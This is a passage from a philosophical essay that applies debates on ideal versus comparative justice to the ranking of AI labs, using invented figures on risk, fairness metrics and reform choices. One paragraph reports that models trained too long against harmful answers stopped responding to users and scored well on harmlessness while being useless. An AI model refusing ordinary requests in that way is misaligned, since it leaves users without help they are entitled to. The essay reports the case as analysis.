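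Under this order, the country with a free press in the earlier comparison ranks above the one that looks after its poor, because press freedom is a basic liberty. Boot's version of the priority applies only when people are above a minimum level of welfare, so the ranking might be different if the poor were starving.

In *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, Riley gives an example with three societies. The first legally bars an ethnic group from advancement and political participation, and has extreme, racially entrenched inequality. The second protects the basic liberties, but its worst-off citizens are poorer than they need to be. The third also protects the basic liberties, and its worst-off citizens are better off than those in the second. Riley says a follower of Rawls would rank the third society highest and the first lowest, but someone who did not know the theory might be unable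 to rank the second and third.

His example, however, requires only the criterion that the position of the worst-off matters, not Rawls's order of priority. The second and third societies both protect the basic liberties, and the third does better on the difference principle, so it would rank higher whichever principle came first. Boot has a case that does depend on the order, in which one society offers fairer educational opportunities and another distributes goods more equally. Under Rawls's theory, the society with the more equal distribution is more just if the goods are basic liberties, but the one with fairer opportunities is more just if they are income and wealth.

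Valentini accepts Sen's point that Rawls's ranking has gaps. Sen also doubts the order itself, which could be wrong for some pairs even if it settles a great many. In a passage that Bénicourt quotes, Sen accepts that liberty should have some kind of priority but calls total priority "almost certainly an overkill."

### What Robeyns and Gilabert want from ideals

In her Crooked Timber post *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, the political philosopher Ingrid Robeyns rejects Sen's redundancy claim. She compares two welfare states. One has low taxes on earnings, little job security and many badly paid workers. The other has higher taxes, a decent minimum wage and unemployment benefits. The second has fewer working poor, and its poor are better off, but it has more long-term unemployment. Robeyns thinks it is not easy to say which is more just. She observes that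 people in actual political debates turn to principles such as equality of opportunity, or to an idea of what makes a life go well. She classes these as transcendental principles.

Sen answers that ideals of justice can motivate people who are comparing imperfect societies, even if no one has identified an ideal society. A voter may prefer the second welfare state because she cares more about poverty than unemployment, without deciding what a perfect one would do about pensions. Robeyns herself says the principles she has in mind may be incomplete, vague and plural, and that people do not have to agree on them. If so, much of what she calls transcendental theory is a set of criteria, and Sen does not think such criteria are redundant.

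Her argument in *Are transcendental theories of justice redundant?* (Robeyns 2010), the journal version of the post, is harder to answer in this way. In many liberal societies, after decades of feminist activism, a large number of citizens believe that men and women are already treated justly. Robeyns argues that we can't assess this belief without specifying what full gender justice would require. A lab makes the same sort of claim when it responds to every complaint by saying that it already does all anyone could ask of it.

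But refuting such a claim takes much less than confirming it. If employers pay women less than men for the same work, a critic can refute the claim that gender justice is complete by pointing out that a society with equal pay would be more just in that respect. To confirm the claim, someone would need a complete list of what gender justice requires and have to check every item. In the same way, an outsider can refute a lab's claim to perfection by finding one serious fault that it could have corrected, but could not confirm the claim without a full account of what the lab ought to do.

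Pablo Gilabert, another political philosopher, defends ideals for a different reason. In *Comparative Assessments of Justice, Political Feasibility, and Ideal Theory* (2012), he argues that philosophers should keep pursuing ambitious theories of justice, including perfect justice, as long as they think carefully about feasibility. In *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), he separates evaluative judgements, about what people ought to bring about if they can, from prescriptive ones, about what they ought to do under their present constraints. He imagines workers deciding whether to strike for a 20% raise, which they probably would not get, or a 10% raise, which they probably would. If they are very poor, it may be right to ask for 10%, even though 20% would be the better result. He also thinks people can have a duty to expand what they will be able to do later.

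Gilabert's approach gives a reason to keep proof of safety as a criterion even if no lab can yet prove that a powerful new model is safe, and every lab would therefore get the same score. Labs might have a duty to develop the science that would make such proof possible. Sen could accept this too, because judges could rank labs by how much each contributes to that science, and proof of safety, though very demanding, would still be only one criterion.

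### Knowing when to stop

One of Valentini's arguments concerns the ideal itself and not only the criteria. Justice has an upper limit on some views but not on others. If it consists in maximising total happiness, a society could in principle always become more just by adding happiness. But if a society fully satisfied Rawls's principles, no further reform could make it more just. Valentini argues that if justice has a limit, people need to know where it is to tell whether to change their institutions or preserve them.

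Sen's comparative approach does give a society one reason to stop reforming, which is that no available option is better than the present one. But this can be true of a perfectly just society or of a terrible one that has no way to improve. The comparison alone doesn't distinguish the two, even though people in the terrible society would have reason to keep looking for new options. Valentini is right on this point that ranking the alternatives leaves something out.

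This matters more the closer anyone is to the limit. A traveller a thousand miles from the coast can head towards it without knowing exactly where the land ends. For labs, the limit may matter sooner for some criteria than for others. A lab could plausibly reach a point where it has told outsiders everything they need to know, and publishing more would only waste their time. It is much less clear that security against theft has such a point, because thieves improve too. An upper limit is also different from a pass mark, since a lab could be good enough long before it had nothing left to improve.

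### A priority rule for labs

The lab with stronger security and the lab with more candour are hard to compare because each is better in one way. A priority rule can settle the matter. For example, the judges could compare the labs first by their risk of causing a catastrophe, and consider everything else only if they are equal on that.

The rule requires the judges to estimate how much each failing contributes to catastrophic risk. It gives neither security nor candour automatic priority. Suppose, with invented figures, that the more secure lab has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe because someone steals a model, and a 4 in 10,000 chance of causing one through a fault it conceals. For the more candid lab, the chances are 3 in 10,000 from theft and 1 in 10,000 from a concealed fault. Chances this small can be added with little error, so the total is about 5 in 10,000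 for the more secure lab and 4 in 10,000 for the more candid one, which therefore ranks higher. If the more secure lab's risk from concealed faults were 2 in 10,000 instead of 4, its total would be about 3 in 10,000 and it would rank higher.

The judges didn't have to describe a perfect lab to reach either result. They did need estimates of risk, and for real labs these could be so uncertain that the rule would leave the pair unranked. Even so, the rule lets them ask how catastrophes are likely to happen instead of how much security a given amount of candour is worth, which they could not learn from any inspection.

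A strict version of the rule has the fault Sen finds in Rawls's priority for liberty. Two labs will almost never have exactly equal risks, so the other criteria would almost never count. A lab that cheated its customers and mistreated its staff would rank above an honest one if its catastrophic risk were lower by one in a billion.

An obvious fix is to ignore small differences in risk. The judges might count two labs as equally risky if their risks differ by less than 1 in 10,000, and then compare how well the labs treat their users. Three more invented labs show how this can go wrong.

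| Invented figures | Yearly catastrophic risk, per 10,000 | Treatment of users, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab D | 4.0 | 3 |
| Lab E | 4.8 | 5 |
| Lab F | 5.6 | 7 |

The risks of D and E differ by only 0.8, so the judges treat them as equal and rank E higher because it is better to its users. E and F also differ by 0.8, and F ranks above E for the same reason. But D and F differ by 1.6, which is too much to ignore, so D ranks above F. The rankings form a cycle in which each lab ranks below one of the others, as with Boot's three voting parties, although here a single rule produces the cycle.

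The judges can avoid the circle by using fixed bands of risk. If one band runs from 4 up to 5 and the next from 5 up to 6, D and E share a band and F is in a worse one, and the order is E, D, F. But a lab at 4.99 and a lab at 5.01 then fall into different bands, although their risks hardly differ. Alternatively, the judges could give catastrophic risk a very large weight without giving it absolute priority. This avoids both problems, but they would then have to say how much better a lab's treatment of users must be to make up for a given amount of risk, which is the kind of trade-off the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

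### Whether the rule needs a view of what labs are for

One can argue for putting catastrophic risk first without mentioning a lab's purpose. A catastrophe could be irreversible, it would harm people who never agreed to the risk, and it might kill the customers and employees whom the other criteria are meant to protect. These reasons come from general morality and apply just as well to a chemical plant, so people with very different ideas about AI can accept them.

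They support giving catastrophic risk great weight, but not absolute priority. Most people accept chemical plants that add a little danger because they want what the plants make. How much danger is acceptable depends partly on what the product is worth, and judging that requires some idea of what the plant is for. A rule that gave risk absolute priority would ignore this, and would also rank any bakery above every frontier developer. The natural objection is that a bakery isn't a better lab, because it doesn't do what labs are supposed to do.

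Saying what an institution is for still requires much less than describing a perfect one. Someone who knows that a fire brigade exists to put out fires and rescue people can conclude that arriving quickly matters more than keeping the engines polished, without knowing how many stations a perfect brigade would have. Rawls's theory has a similar starting point. As Valentini explains, he bases his choice of principles on the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation among free and equal citizens. He uses this idea of what society is to find the principles of a just one.

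A safety-focused lab's purpose seems to support the rule directly. Such a lab justifies its existence by safety, so it can hardly object if people judge it first by how much danger it creates. But Anthropic's stated purpose covers benefits as well as risks, and does not settle which come first when they conflict. Someone who thinks labs exist mainly to prevent disasters would ignore only tiny differences in risk, while someone who thinks they exist mainly to cure diseases might accept a larger difference from a lab that was much better at finding cures. Both could put catastrophic risk first and still disagree about how wide the bands should be, because they disagree about what labs are for.

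## Measuring the gap from an ideal: the lesson of algorithmic fairness

Rawls's idea of judging institutions by their distance from an ideal suggests a simple method of reform: describe the ideal, measure how far reality falls short, and adopt any policy that narrows the gap. To apply it to a lab, someone could list what a perfect developer would do, score the lab on each item and tell it to raise its lowest scores. Sen pointed out that different ways of measuring the distance give different answers. Research on fair algorithms shows that the method can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the measure.

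Research on algorithmic fairness concerns machine learning programs, which learn from past data to make predictions, such as which borrowers will repay a loan. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue that most attempts to make these programs fair are small-scale exercises in ideal theory and share its faults.

### From an ideal of fairness to a number

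Researchers in this field usually begin with an ideal, for example that a person's sex or race should make no difference to a decision, and then express it as a fairness metric, a number that measures how far two groups are from equal in some respect. One of the simplest, demographic parity, compares the share of each group that gets a favourable decision. If a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. Finally, the researchers adjust the program so that it predicts as well as possible while keeping the gap small.

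The same ideal can be measured in more than one way. "Race should make no difference" could mean that decisions have no statistical connection with race, or that race does not cause them, and the two readings can lead to different verdicts on the same case. To apply the causal reading, researchers also need to know how the data came about, and they may not.

Fazelpour and Lipton also describe a judge who denies parole to every defendant, regardless of the facts. A metric that compares groups shows no gap because the judge treats them all equally, but the defendants can still complain that nobody considered their cases properly. Similarly, if every frontier developer released its models untested, comparing developers would reveal nothing wrong. These comparisons miss the problem because they measure only equality. The judge would clearly fall short of an ideal that included each defendant's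 right to a proper hearing.

### Graduate admissions

One of their cases comes from earlier work by Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. They studied methods that try to admit men and women at equal rates without the software considering an applicant's gender. Both conditions sound like features of a fair world.

If the program would otherwise admit men at a higher rate, it has to favour women without knowing which applicants are women. It can do this by favouring characteristics more common among women, such as an interest in human-computer interaction, and penalising those more common among men, such as an interest in machine learning. This helps men who apply to study human-computer interaction and hurts women who apply to study machine learning.

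In an invented example, a programme has 100 applicants for 40 places. At first it admits 20% of applicants in human-computer interaction and 60% of those in machine learning. Within each field, it admits men and women at equal rates.

| Invented figures | Applicants | Admitted at first | Admitted after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, human-computer interaction | 40 | 8 | 16 |
| Men, human-computer interaction | 10 | 2 | 4 |
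| Women, machine learning | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Men, machine learning | 40 | 24 | 16 |

The programme at first admits 14 of the 50 women (28%) and 26 of the 50 men (52%). Suppose it can see each applicant's field but not their gender. If it admits a share *h* of applicants in human-computer interaction and a share *m* in machine learning, the overall rate is 0.8*h* + 0.2*m* for women and 0.2*h* + 0.8*m* for men. The two rates are equal only if *h* = *m*. With 40 places for 100 applicants, *h* and *m* must then both be 40%.

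The adjusted program admits 20 women and 20 men, so the gap disappears. But the number of women admitted in machine learning, where they were already scarce, falls from six to four. Fazelpour and Lipton add that such a policy could encourage women to apply only in fields where they are already well represented. They do not measure how applicants respond, but the policy harms women who apply in machine learning whether or not it changes where women apply.

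A lab could narrow a gap just as misleadingly. Suppose an ideal lab's models would never behave dangerously in tests, and a real lab reduces the number of dangerous behaviours it finds from 40 to 10. The lab may have made its models safer or may have tested them less, but a critic who looks only at the number would praise it either way.

### Whose gap is it?

Similar gaps can have different causes. Fazelpour and Lipton compare gaps in representation between groups of students in American universities. The gap between white and East Asian students appears to favour the East Asian students, despite a history of discrimination against them, while the gap between white and Black students results from discrimination. Both gaps violate demographic parity, but they don't necessarily call for the same change in admissions.

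Even when discrimination caused a gap, the metric does not show who discriminated. If schools give one group a worse education, that group may do worse when applying for jobs. An employer cannot tell from the gap in its hiring how much is the schools' fault and how much is its own. The employer might have a duty to help even if the schools are at fault, but showing this requires a separate argument about responsibility.

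The same problem arises with labs. Suppose an ideal lab would give outside scientists eight weeks to examine a new model, and three real labs each give them two. The first fears losing customers to a rival that is about to release a similar model. The second lab's chief executive wants to announce the model at a conference. The third is obeying a government order that restricts access on security grounds. All three fall short by six weeks, but only the second lab's shortfall is entirely its own choice.

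The remedies differ too. For the first lab, a rule that gave every company the same testing period might work better than blame. A critic could reasonably tell the second lab to wait, while the third needs the government to change its order. However, the pressure on the first lab does not make its model safer, and does not fully excuse the lab if it helped start the race.

Scoring a lab against an ideal can also earn it praise for closing a gap that hardly matters. Doubling the length of a safety report would bring a lab closer to an ideal of full disclosure even if the new pages contained nothing that outsiders needed to know. Fazelpour and Lipton give the example of Pymetrics, a hiring software company that used only demographic parity to describe its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias." They warn that companies can choose a convenient metric and use it to deflect criticism.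 A lab could do the same by choosing which parts of its safety framework to have scored.

### Closing one gap and widening another

Sometimes nobody can close all the gaps at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bank has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In the first group 50 would repay, and in the second only 20 would. In both groups, the bank's program approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so its error rates are equal.

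In the first group, the bank approves 40 people who would repay and 10 who would not, so 80% of its approved borrowers repay. In the second, it approves 16 who would repay and 16 who would not, so 50% repay. The bank could make these percentages equal by changing whom it approves, but it would have to give up equal error rates unless it could avoid lending to anyone who would not repay.

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several results of this kind. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude that the bank cannot remove every disparity by its own actions, because it controls its predictions but not the history that left the groups with different chances of repaying. This is a narrower conclusion than the one people sometimes draw, that fairness is impossible. The bank has to decide which disparities matter most, and the ideal of having none does not help it decide. Similarly, a single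 lab cannot end a race, so a critic who scores it on its distance from an ideal industry is partly scoring what its rivals do.

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when a market cannot meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting more of the others can make things worse. *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) gives privacy as an example of the general problem. People in a perfectly just society might be completely open with each other, but abolishing privacy protections now would probably do harm because imbalances of power would remain. Similarly, labs in an ideal industry might share every method they discover for bypassing a model's safeguards. A lab that did so while criminals were still looking for such methods would be closer to the ideal but might cause more harm.

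### What an idealised picture can hide

The problems so far have come from how people measure and close gaps, but the philosopher Charles Mills thought the trouble could begin earlier, with the picture of the ideal. In *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology*, Mills (2005) objected to relying on "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual" (quoted in Estrada 2020, *Ideal theory in AI ethics*), though not to moral ideals as such. Theorists who do this leave out domination, exploitation and oppression, and so miss the facts that explain most real injustice. Mills thought the approach appeals to privileged people because their lives come closest to the ideal, so they notice less conflict between it and reality.

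Someone could idealise a lab by imagining a single careful decision-maker who weighs a new model's benefits against its risks on behalf of humanity. This picture omits investors who want a return, employees who own shares, and people who would bear the risks without having any say. A critic who used it might assess the lab's reasoning without ever asking why the lab should be the one to decide. Employees might find the picture especially natural because they take part in the decisions and know their colleagues to be thoughtful.

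A defender of ideal theory can correctly reply that an idealised model isn't meant to describe any actual lab, so anyone who treats it as a description is at fault. But most of Mills's complaint still applies, because he was criticising a habit among theorists. If people who study an imaginary lab rarely go on to study real ones, the harm is the same.

Estrada asks why AI ethics researchers were so drawn to this habit. He wanted an explanation that did not accuse them of bad faith, and he found part of it in the field's mix of disciplines. Many of its computer scientists have little training in ethics, and many of its ethicists know little about the algorithms. They can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and work together on a formula for it, but deciding what fairness requires in a particular hospital or police department is much harder.

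Estrada thinks money and social position also play a part. Technology companies help fund the research, and the scholars tend to be enthusiastic about technology and seldom argue for banning it except in narrow uses. They criticise particular algorithms more readily than the economic system that produces them. Estrada wants researchers to start from how technology actually affects people, especially those who already face discrimination. His essay relies largely on his experience of the field and does not test whether industry funding changes what researchers write, so it is better evidence of a conflict of interest than of its effects.

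The terms people use to discuss labs have a similar appeal. A lab's executives, investors and critics can all agree that it should be "responsible" as long as nobody specifies what it would have to give up. If the lab also funds researchers who study responsibility, those researchers have some reason to keep the discussion general. That incentive is a reason to ask for specifics, though it does not show that the researchers are wrong.

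But people can disagree about which facts count as "actual". Estrada thinks AI ethics has made progress by moving away from scenarios about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and towards harms that are already occurring. Many of Anthropic's critics worry about a catastrophe that has not occurred. They could accept Estrada's case against idealised models but reject his view of which dangers deserve attention.

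### Treating ideals as hypotheses

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, author of *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), proposes a different use for ideals. As Fazelpour and Lipton explain, she wants theorists to start with a problem that people can reasonably complain about, look for its causes, and work out who has the responsibility and the power to change them. An ideal is then a hypothesis about what would solve the problem. If people try it and the problem persists, they have a reason to revise the ideal as well as the policy.

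Anderson's book on racial segregation uses the ideal of a race-blind society as an example. If justice means ignoring race, ending affirmative action appears to make society more just. But where people have long suffered because of their race, ignoring race might leave the damage in place. Under Anderson's method, race-blindness is a proposed remedy, and people should judge it partly by how it affects the disadvantages that prompted the complaint.

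For a lab, the starting point might be that engineers knew about several serious faults before a model's release, but senior managers learned of them only afterwards. Investigators would first have to find out why. Perhaps the engineers feared losing their bonuses, or reported the faults to a middle manager under pressure to meet a deadline. Someone might then propose the ideal of a lab in which any employee can halt a release.

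By that ideal, the lab closes the gap as soon as it grants the power to halt a release. Investigators following Anderson's approach would wait to see whether faults reached senior managers sooner. If no one ever used the power because halting a release would cost their colleagues money, the lab would have met the ideal without solving the problem. A confidential channel to someone outside the company might work better, even if it made the lab look less like the ideal.

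The political scientist Benjamin Hertzberg, in a comment on *The Imperative of Integration*, argues that Anderson underrates the role of political ideals in defining social problems. In *Reply to Critics of The Imperative of Integration* (2014), Anderson agrees that he and other commentators raise important questions about how her method should treat ideals. The engineers' silence counts as a problem only if one thinks that managers ought to know about serious faults, but that is a single criterion, not a full account of a perfect lab.

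A more serious limitation for labs is that some hypotheses are too dangerous to test by waiting for failures. A company can try out a reporting system and change it if faults still go unreported, but it cannot responsibly find out whether its safeguards prevent a global catastrophe by seeing whether one happens. It would have to rely on evidence from minor failures, deliberate attempts to break the safeguards and experience in other industries. This evidence is weaker, because a safeguard that stops every small accident might still fail against a much more capable model.

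### Training models by comparison

According to Pattison, developers of language models have largely stopped using the approach that Fazelpour and Lipton criticised. He points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method in which nobody has to describe a perfect answer. The model gives two answers to the same question, and a person (or another model) chooses the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

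Developers also pay people to write prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and they correct new faults after release. Pattison compares this to climbing out of a pit, which people can do by many routes without first identifying the highest mountain nearby. He takes the steady improvement of language models as evidence that ideal theory is not necessary.

In an early version of Anthropic's method for using written principles, a model criticised and revised its own answers using a list of 16 principles, which the researchers said they had selected ad hoc. Pattison does not think such a list amounts to a theory of perfect justice, though he acknowledges that developers could include one. He also says that developers' policies mostly forbid harms and do not describe an ideal. That claim was easier to defend in March 2025, when he wrote, than after Anthropic published its 2026 constitution,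 which describes the character it wants its models to have.

Pattison shows that people can improve something complicated by comparing one version with another. But his example concerns companies judging their models, and outsiders judging a company have much less to work with. A developer can produce thousands of pairs of answers and ask someone to pick the better one in each. Outsiders have only a few frontier labs to compare, and nobody can rerun a year of a lab's history with a different decision.

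The training method can also fail in much the same way as a fairness metric. Pattison notes that when engineers trained models for too long to avoid harmful answers, the models stopped responding to users. Refusing almost always avoids harm, so a model can score well on harmlessness while being useless. The developers had not started from an ideal of a perfect model, which suggests that pursuing a partial measure too hard can cause trouble with or without an ideal.

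### Changing the measure and keeping the ideal

A defender of ideal theory can therefore accept most of these criticisms and blame the measure rather than the ideal. The admissions program failed the women who applied in machine learning. This shows that hiding applicants' gender and equalising overall admission rates is a poor way to reach a world where gender makes no difference to anyone's chances, but it does not show that wanting such a world is wrong.

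*Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Barrett 2026) considers a version of this reply. A perfectly just society might have no institutions for compensating victims of injustice, because it would have no victims. Abolishing those institutions in an unjust society would make it look more like the perfect one but would also make it worse. The defender can answer that distance from the ideal should be measured by the amount of oppression, not by how closely the institutions match. On that measure, abolishing compensation would move the society further from the ideal.

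Barrett thinks Sen's redundancy objection applies to this answer, because people who can measure oppression can rank the two societies without mentioning a perfect one. But the objection does not show that the ideal is false or that nobody should hope to achieve it.

*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) also distinguishes aim from measure. It separates what a theory of justice distributes, such as money, from the rule for distributing it, such as equality. Rawls measured people's shares mainly by resources, which for him included rights and opportunities as well as income. Sen and others replied that people need different amounts of resources to live equally well, and preferred to measure what people are able to do and be. A person who has to pay for a wheelchair, for example, can do less with the same income than someone who does not need one. One can accept this criticism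 of the measure and still believe in equality.

Safety budgets raise the same issue. Suppose an ideal lab could detect and stop any dangerous behaviour by its models, and critics measure each lab's progress towards this ideal by how much it spends on safety. If two labs spend the same amount but one has far more powerful models, which are harder to control, that lab would be less able to stop them. The critics would have good reason to test how well each lab can detect and stop dangerous behaviour instead of comparing budgets, but they would have no reason to give up the ideal.

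## Whether step-by-step improvement needs a long-term target

A reform can be an improvement and still be a mistake if it blocks a better one later. Sen's mountain analogy leaves out this problem because nobody in it has to travel between mountains. Institutions have to move from one arrangement to the next, and what a lab or a government does this year affects what it will be able to do in ten years. Some defenders of ideal theory therefore argue that reformers need a long-term target.

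### Rawls's conditions for a step

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls writes that nonideal theory is about how a society might achieve a long-term goal or work towards it, usually in gradual steps. These steps should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. Ideal theory has to supply the goal first. *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View* (Carroll 2016) describes this as the target view of ideal theory, in which the ideal is a destination and nonideal theory is the search for a path to it.

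Suppose the long-term goal is for independent inspectors to examine every frontier model before its release. An employee who stole a rival lab's unreleased model and gave it to inspectors might advance this goal, but the theft would probably be impermissible. A bill that no legislature would pass is not politically possible. A pledge that every lab signs and then ignores is permissible and politically possible, but not effective.

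Reformers do not need a long-term goal to apply the first two conditions. Kulicki argues that a comparative theory like Sen's also needs an account of permissible conduct, and he repeats A. John Simmons's observation that Rawls never explains what he means by "permissible". Only the condition about effectiveness refers to a goal, and that goal could be to fix a present problem, such as labs releasing models that no outsider has examined. The conditions alone therefore do not show that reformers need an ideal.

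### Which lower peak is on the way

Simmons's *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) defends Rawls's view that the ideal comes first. In a passage that Carroll quotes, Simmons answers Sen's mountain analogy. He writes that the relative height of two lower peaks "matters conclusively" only if both are on equally feasible paths to the highest one. A climber who chooses the higher of the two may have to come all the way down to reach the highest peak. Simmons thinks that people who start on nonideal theory without an ideal do so blindly.

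Suppose a government can either require labs to test their own models and publish the results, or set up a small public inspectorate that will test the models badly at first. Self-testing might be safer this year. But if the long-term goal is independent inspection, the inspectorate may be the better choice, because later governments can give it more staff and stronger powers.

Simmons thinks the target can be imprecise at first. He says travellers can head for the Himalayas and choose between Everest and K2 when they arrive in India. They still need to know roughly where the serious candidates are.

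His argument shows that ranking options by their immediate results is not enough, but it does not show that anyone needs to describe a perfect system, because options can also be ranked by where they are likely to lead. For example, someone could compare "self-testing now and probably for good" with "weak inspection now and probably strong inspection in ten years". This requires a forecast and a way of judging the results, but a strong inspectorate can be worth aiming for even if it is not the best possible one.

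### Gaus's landscape

The philosopher Gerald Gaus developed the mountain comparison into a formal model in his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). As Wiens (2017) explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, each possible society's height represents how just it would be, and its horizontal position depends on how similar its institutions are to those of other societies. If the landscape has a single peak, like Mount Fuji, Sen is right that nobody needs to locate the summit, because anyone who keeps going uphill will reach it.

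Landscapes have several peaks when institutions affect one another. Suppose one law would require labs to report every dangerous malfunction, and another would protect them from lawsuits over malfunctions they report. With only the first law, labs might stop looking for malfunctions. With only the second, they might report just the ones that could get them sued. Say the present situation scores 40, the reporting law alone 35, the protection law alone 30, and both together 60. A reformer who passes one law at a time, and only if it improves matters, will stay at 40.

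Passing both laws at once solves this problem, and comparing 60 with 40 is enough to justify doing so. Carroll describes Sen as relying on a Mount Fuji landscape, but Sen never says that people may compare only near neighbours. The difficulty is more serious when a society has to change many institutions and can only do so over many years.

Gaus (2018), replying to critics, gives an example with four areas of social life, each run by a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote. This gives 81 possible societies, and ten areas would give 59,049. The scores in the table are his own illustrations, from the point of view of someone whose ideal is a democratic form of market socialism.

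| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby reform | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| Present | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Step towards the ideal | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Ideal | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Letting people vote on public goods, such as roads, makes the society look more like the ideal. But incomes are still unequal, so the wealthy might control the vote, and justice falls to 40. Letting officials set incomes raises justice to 60 but, in Gaus's view, leads away from the ideal by creating a powerful bureaucracy. (Simply counting the areas that match the ideal would put the reformed society no further from it than the present one, so even horizontal distance is partly a matter of judgement.) Gaus calls the decision between the local gain and the ideal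 "The Choice". He argues that it becomes almost certain to arise as the number of institutions and links between them increases.

Carroll uses a calculation by the social scientist Scott Page to show how rare single peaks are. Fourteen houses of different quality can be arranged along a street in about 87 billion orders. Quality rises to one peak and then falls in only 8,192 of these, or about one in ten million. (The worst house must be at one end of the street, the next worst at one end of what remains, and so on, which gives two options for each house except the last.) However, this is the probability of a single peak only if the houses are in random order, and similar societies are often similarly just. The calculation shows that people need a reason to expect a single peak, but it doesn't rule one out.

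A landscape can also be too rugged for an ideal to help. At the extreme, changing one rule could make a society far better or far worse, so only a perfectly accurate map would help. Wiens concludes from Gaus's model that reformers need an ideal only on moderately rugged landscapes, where they can tell which nearby changes are improvements but might end up on a peak that isn't the highest.

Gaus doubts that anyone could draw the map even then. We understand societies like our own fairly well because we have lived in them, but we have to guess how a very different one would work. In his example, the next step towards the ideal would let officials set incomes while people voted on public goods. He cannot say how just that would be, and he thinks the ideal would be even harder to judge because it is further away. He also expects that people would change their minds about the ideal as they got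 close to it. Consulting people with different views would improve the map, but they would disagree more about which society was ideal. Gaus therefore prefers an "Open Society", in which people can explore different ideals, to the pursuit of a single ideal.

The same difference in knowledge affects decisions about AI. A lab can estimate what it would learn from two more weeks of testing. Nobody has seen a world authority license the training of frontier models, and its effects would depend on how governments and companies reacted to one another. This is a good reason not to give up much for such an authority based on a guess. But the long-term effects of the extra testing are uncertain too, and a sure gain this year could still leave no way to make further progress.

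### Wiens against ideal targets

The political philosopher David Wiens thinks that even a correctly described ideal would be of little use as a target. In *Against Ideal Guidance* (2014), he argues that ideals do not tell people which principles to follow in unjust conditions. In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (2014), he argues that people who adopt an ideal as their long-term objective cannot reasonably expect it to lead them to the best society they could achieve. He suggests that philosophers study actual social failures instead.

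Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticised the first paper. In *Against Ideal Guidance, Again* (2022), Wiens conceded that they were largely right and rebuilt the argument. A theorist of ideal justice imagines societies under favourable assumptions, such as that citizens want to act justly, and works out which is best. But the right long-term objective is the best society that people can bring about, and that society might not satisfy those assumptions. To find out whether the ideal and the best achievable society follow the same principles, the theorist has to identify the best achievable society. Anyone who has done that already has a target and doesn't need the ideal.

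Aiming for the achievable society most like the ideal does not help. The theorist would have to check whether that society is the best achievable, which again means identifying the best achievable society directly.

Suppose a theorist assumes that every developer is honest and concludes that labs should report their own test results without inspection. In the best system people can achieve, some developers may still be dishonest, so it would need inspectors. Self-reporting by mostly honest labs would be closer to the theorist's ideal than a system with inspectors, but it might be much worse.

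Erman and Möller object that people usually need a political theory to tell which achievable society is best. Wiens answers that they need a standard for ranking societies. Such a standard, like Boot's ordered criteria, is not a complete ideal.

Wiens allows that ideals have other uses. Because of human psychology, aiming for an unreachable ideal might be the most effective way to reach the best achievable society, though someone would have to show this by comparing the likely results. In a 2025 book, he argues that models of idealistic societies can help people interpret concepts, even though such models cannot show people what to aim for. His argument also leaves room for a different long-term target, the best achievable future, though this may be as hard to identify as the ideal.

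### How likely success has to be

Suppose reformers must choose between a nearby gain and a distant one. Present practice in controlling the dangers of AI scores 40 out of 100, and a modest law on testing would raise this to 50. An international licensing regime would score 90, but its supporters can get it only by giving up the testing law, because politicians who had passed that law would consider the matter settled. If the campaign for the regime fails, the score falls to 30, because the labs will have spent years fighting regulation and dropped some of their voluntary precautions.

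If the campaign's chance of success is *p*, its average score is 90*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 + 60*p*. This is higher than the nearby reform's score of 50 only if *p* is more than one third. In general, *p* must exceed (*r* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*), where *r* is the score of the nearby reform, *d* that of the distant regime and *f* that of a failed attempt.

| Invented example | Chance of success needed |
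|---|---|
| Original scores | More than 33% |
| The nearby law scores 60 instead of 50 | More than 50% |
| A failed campaign ends at 10 instead of 30 | More than 50% |
| The regime is equally likely to score 90 or 60 | More than 44% |
| After a failure, supporters can still get the law | Any chance at all |

The fourth row reflects Gaus's worry about distant arrangements. Even if the campaign succeeds, the regime may work less well than its supporters expect, so the campaign needs a better chance of success to be worthwhile.

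Delay matters too. Suppose we add up the scores for the next 20 years, and the campaign takes ten years, during which the score stays at 40. The law would give 20 years at 50, or 1,000 points. A successful campaign would give ten years at 40 and ten at 90, or 1,300 points, and a failed one would give 700. The campaign would then need a better than even chance of success to beat the law on expected points.

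Learning more before choosing can be better than committing to either option immediately. If the chance of success is 30%, the campaign averages 48 and the law is slightly better. But suppose quiet talks between governments would first reveal whether the campaign would succeed. Supporters could then campaign in the 30% of cases where they would win and take the law in the rest, averaging 62. A reformer who cannot see far ahead therefore has a reason to prefer steps that provide information and are easy to reverse.

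None of these calculations involves a perfect arrangement, and the results would be the same if the scale went up to 1,000. But they depend on treating the average as the right guide. Someone who thought a score of 30 would be intolerable could reasonably demand better odds than one in three.

### Are safety gains gradual or all-or-nothing?

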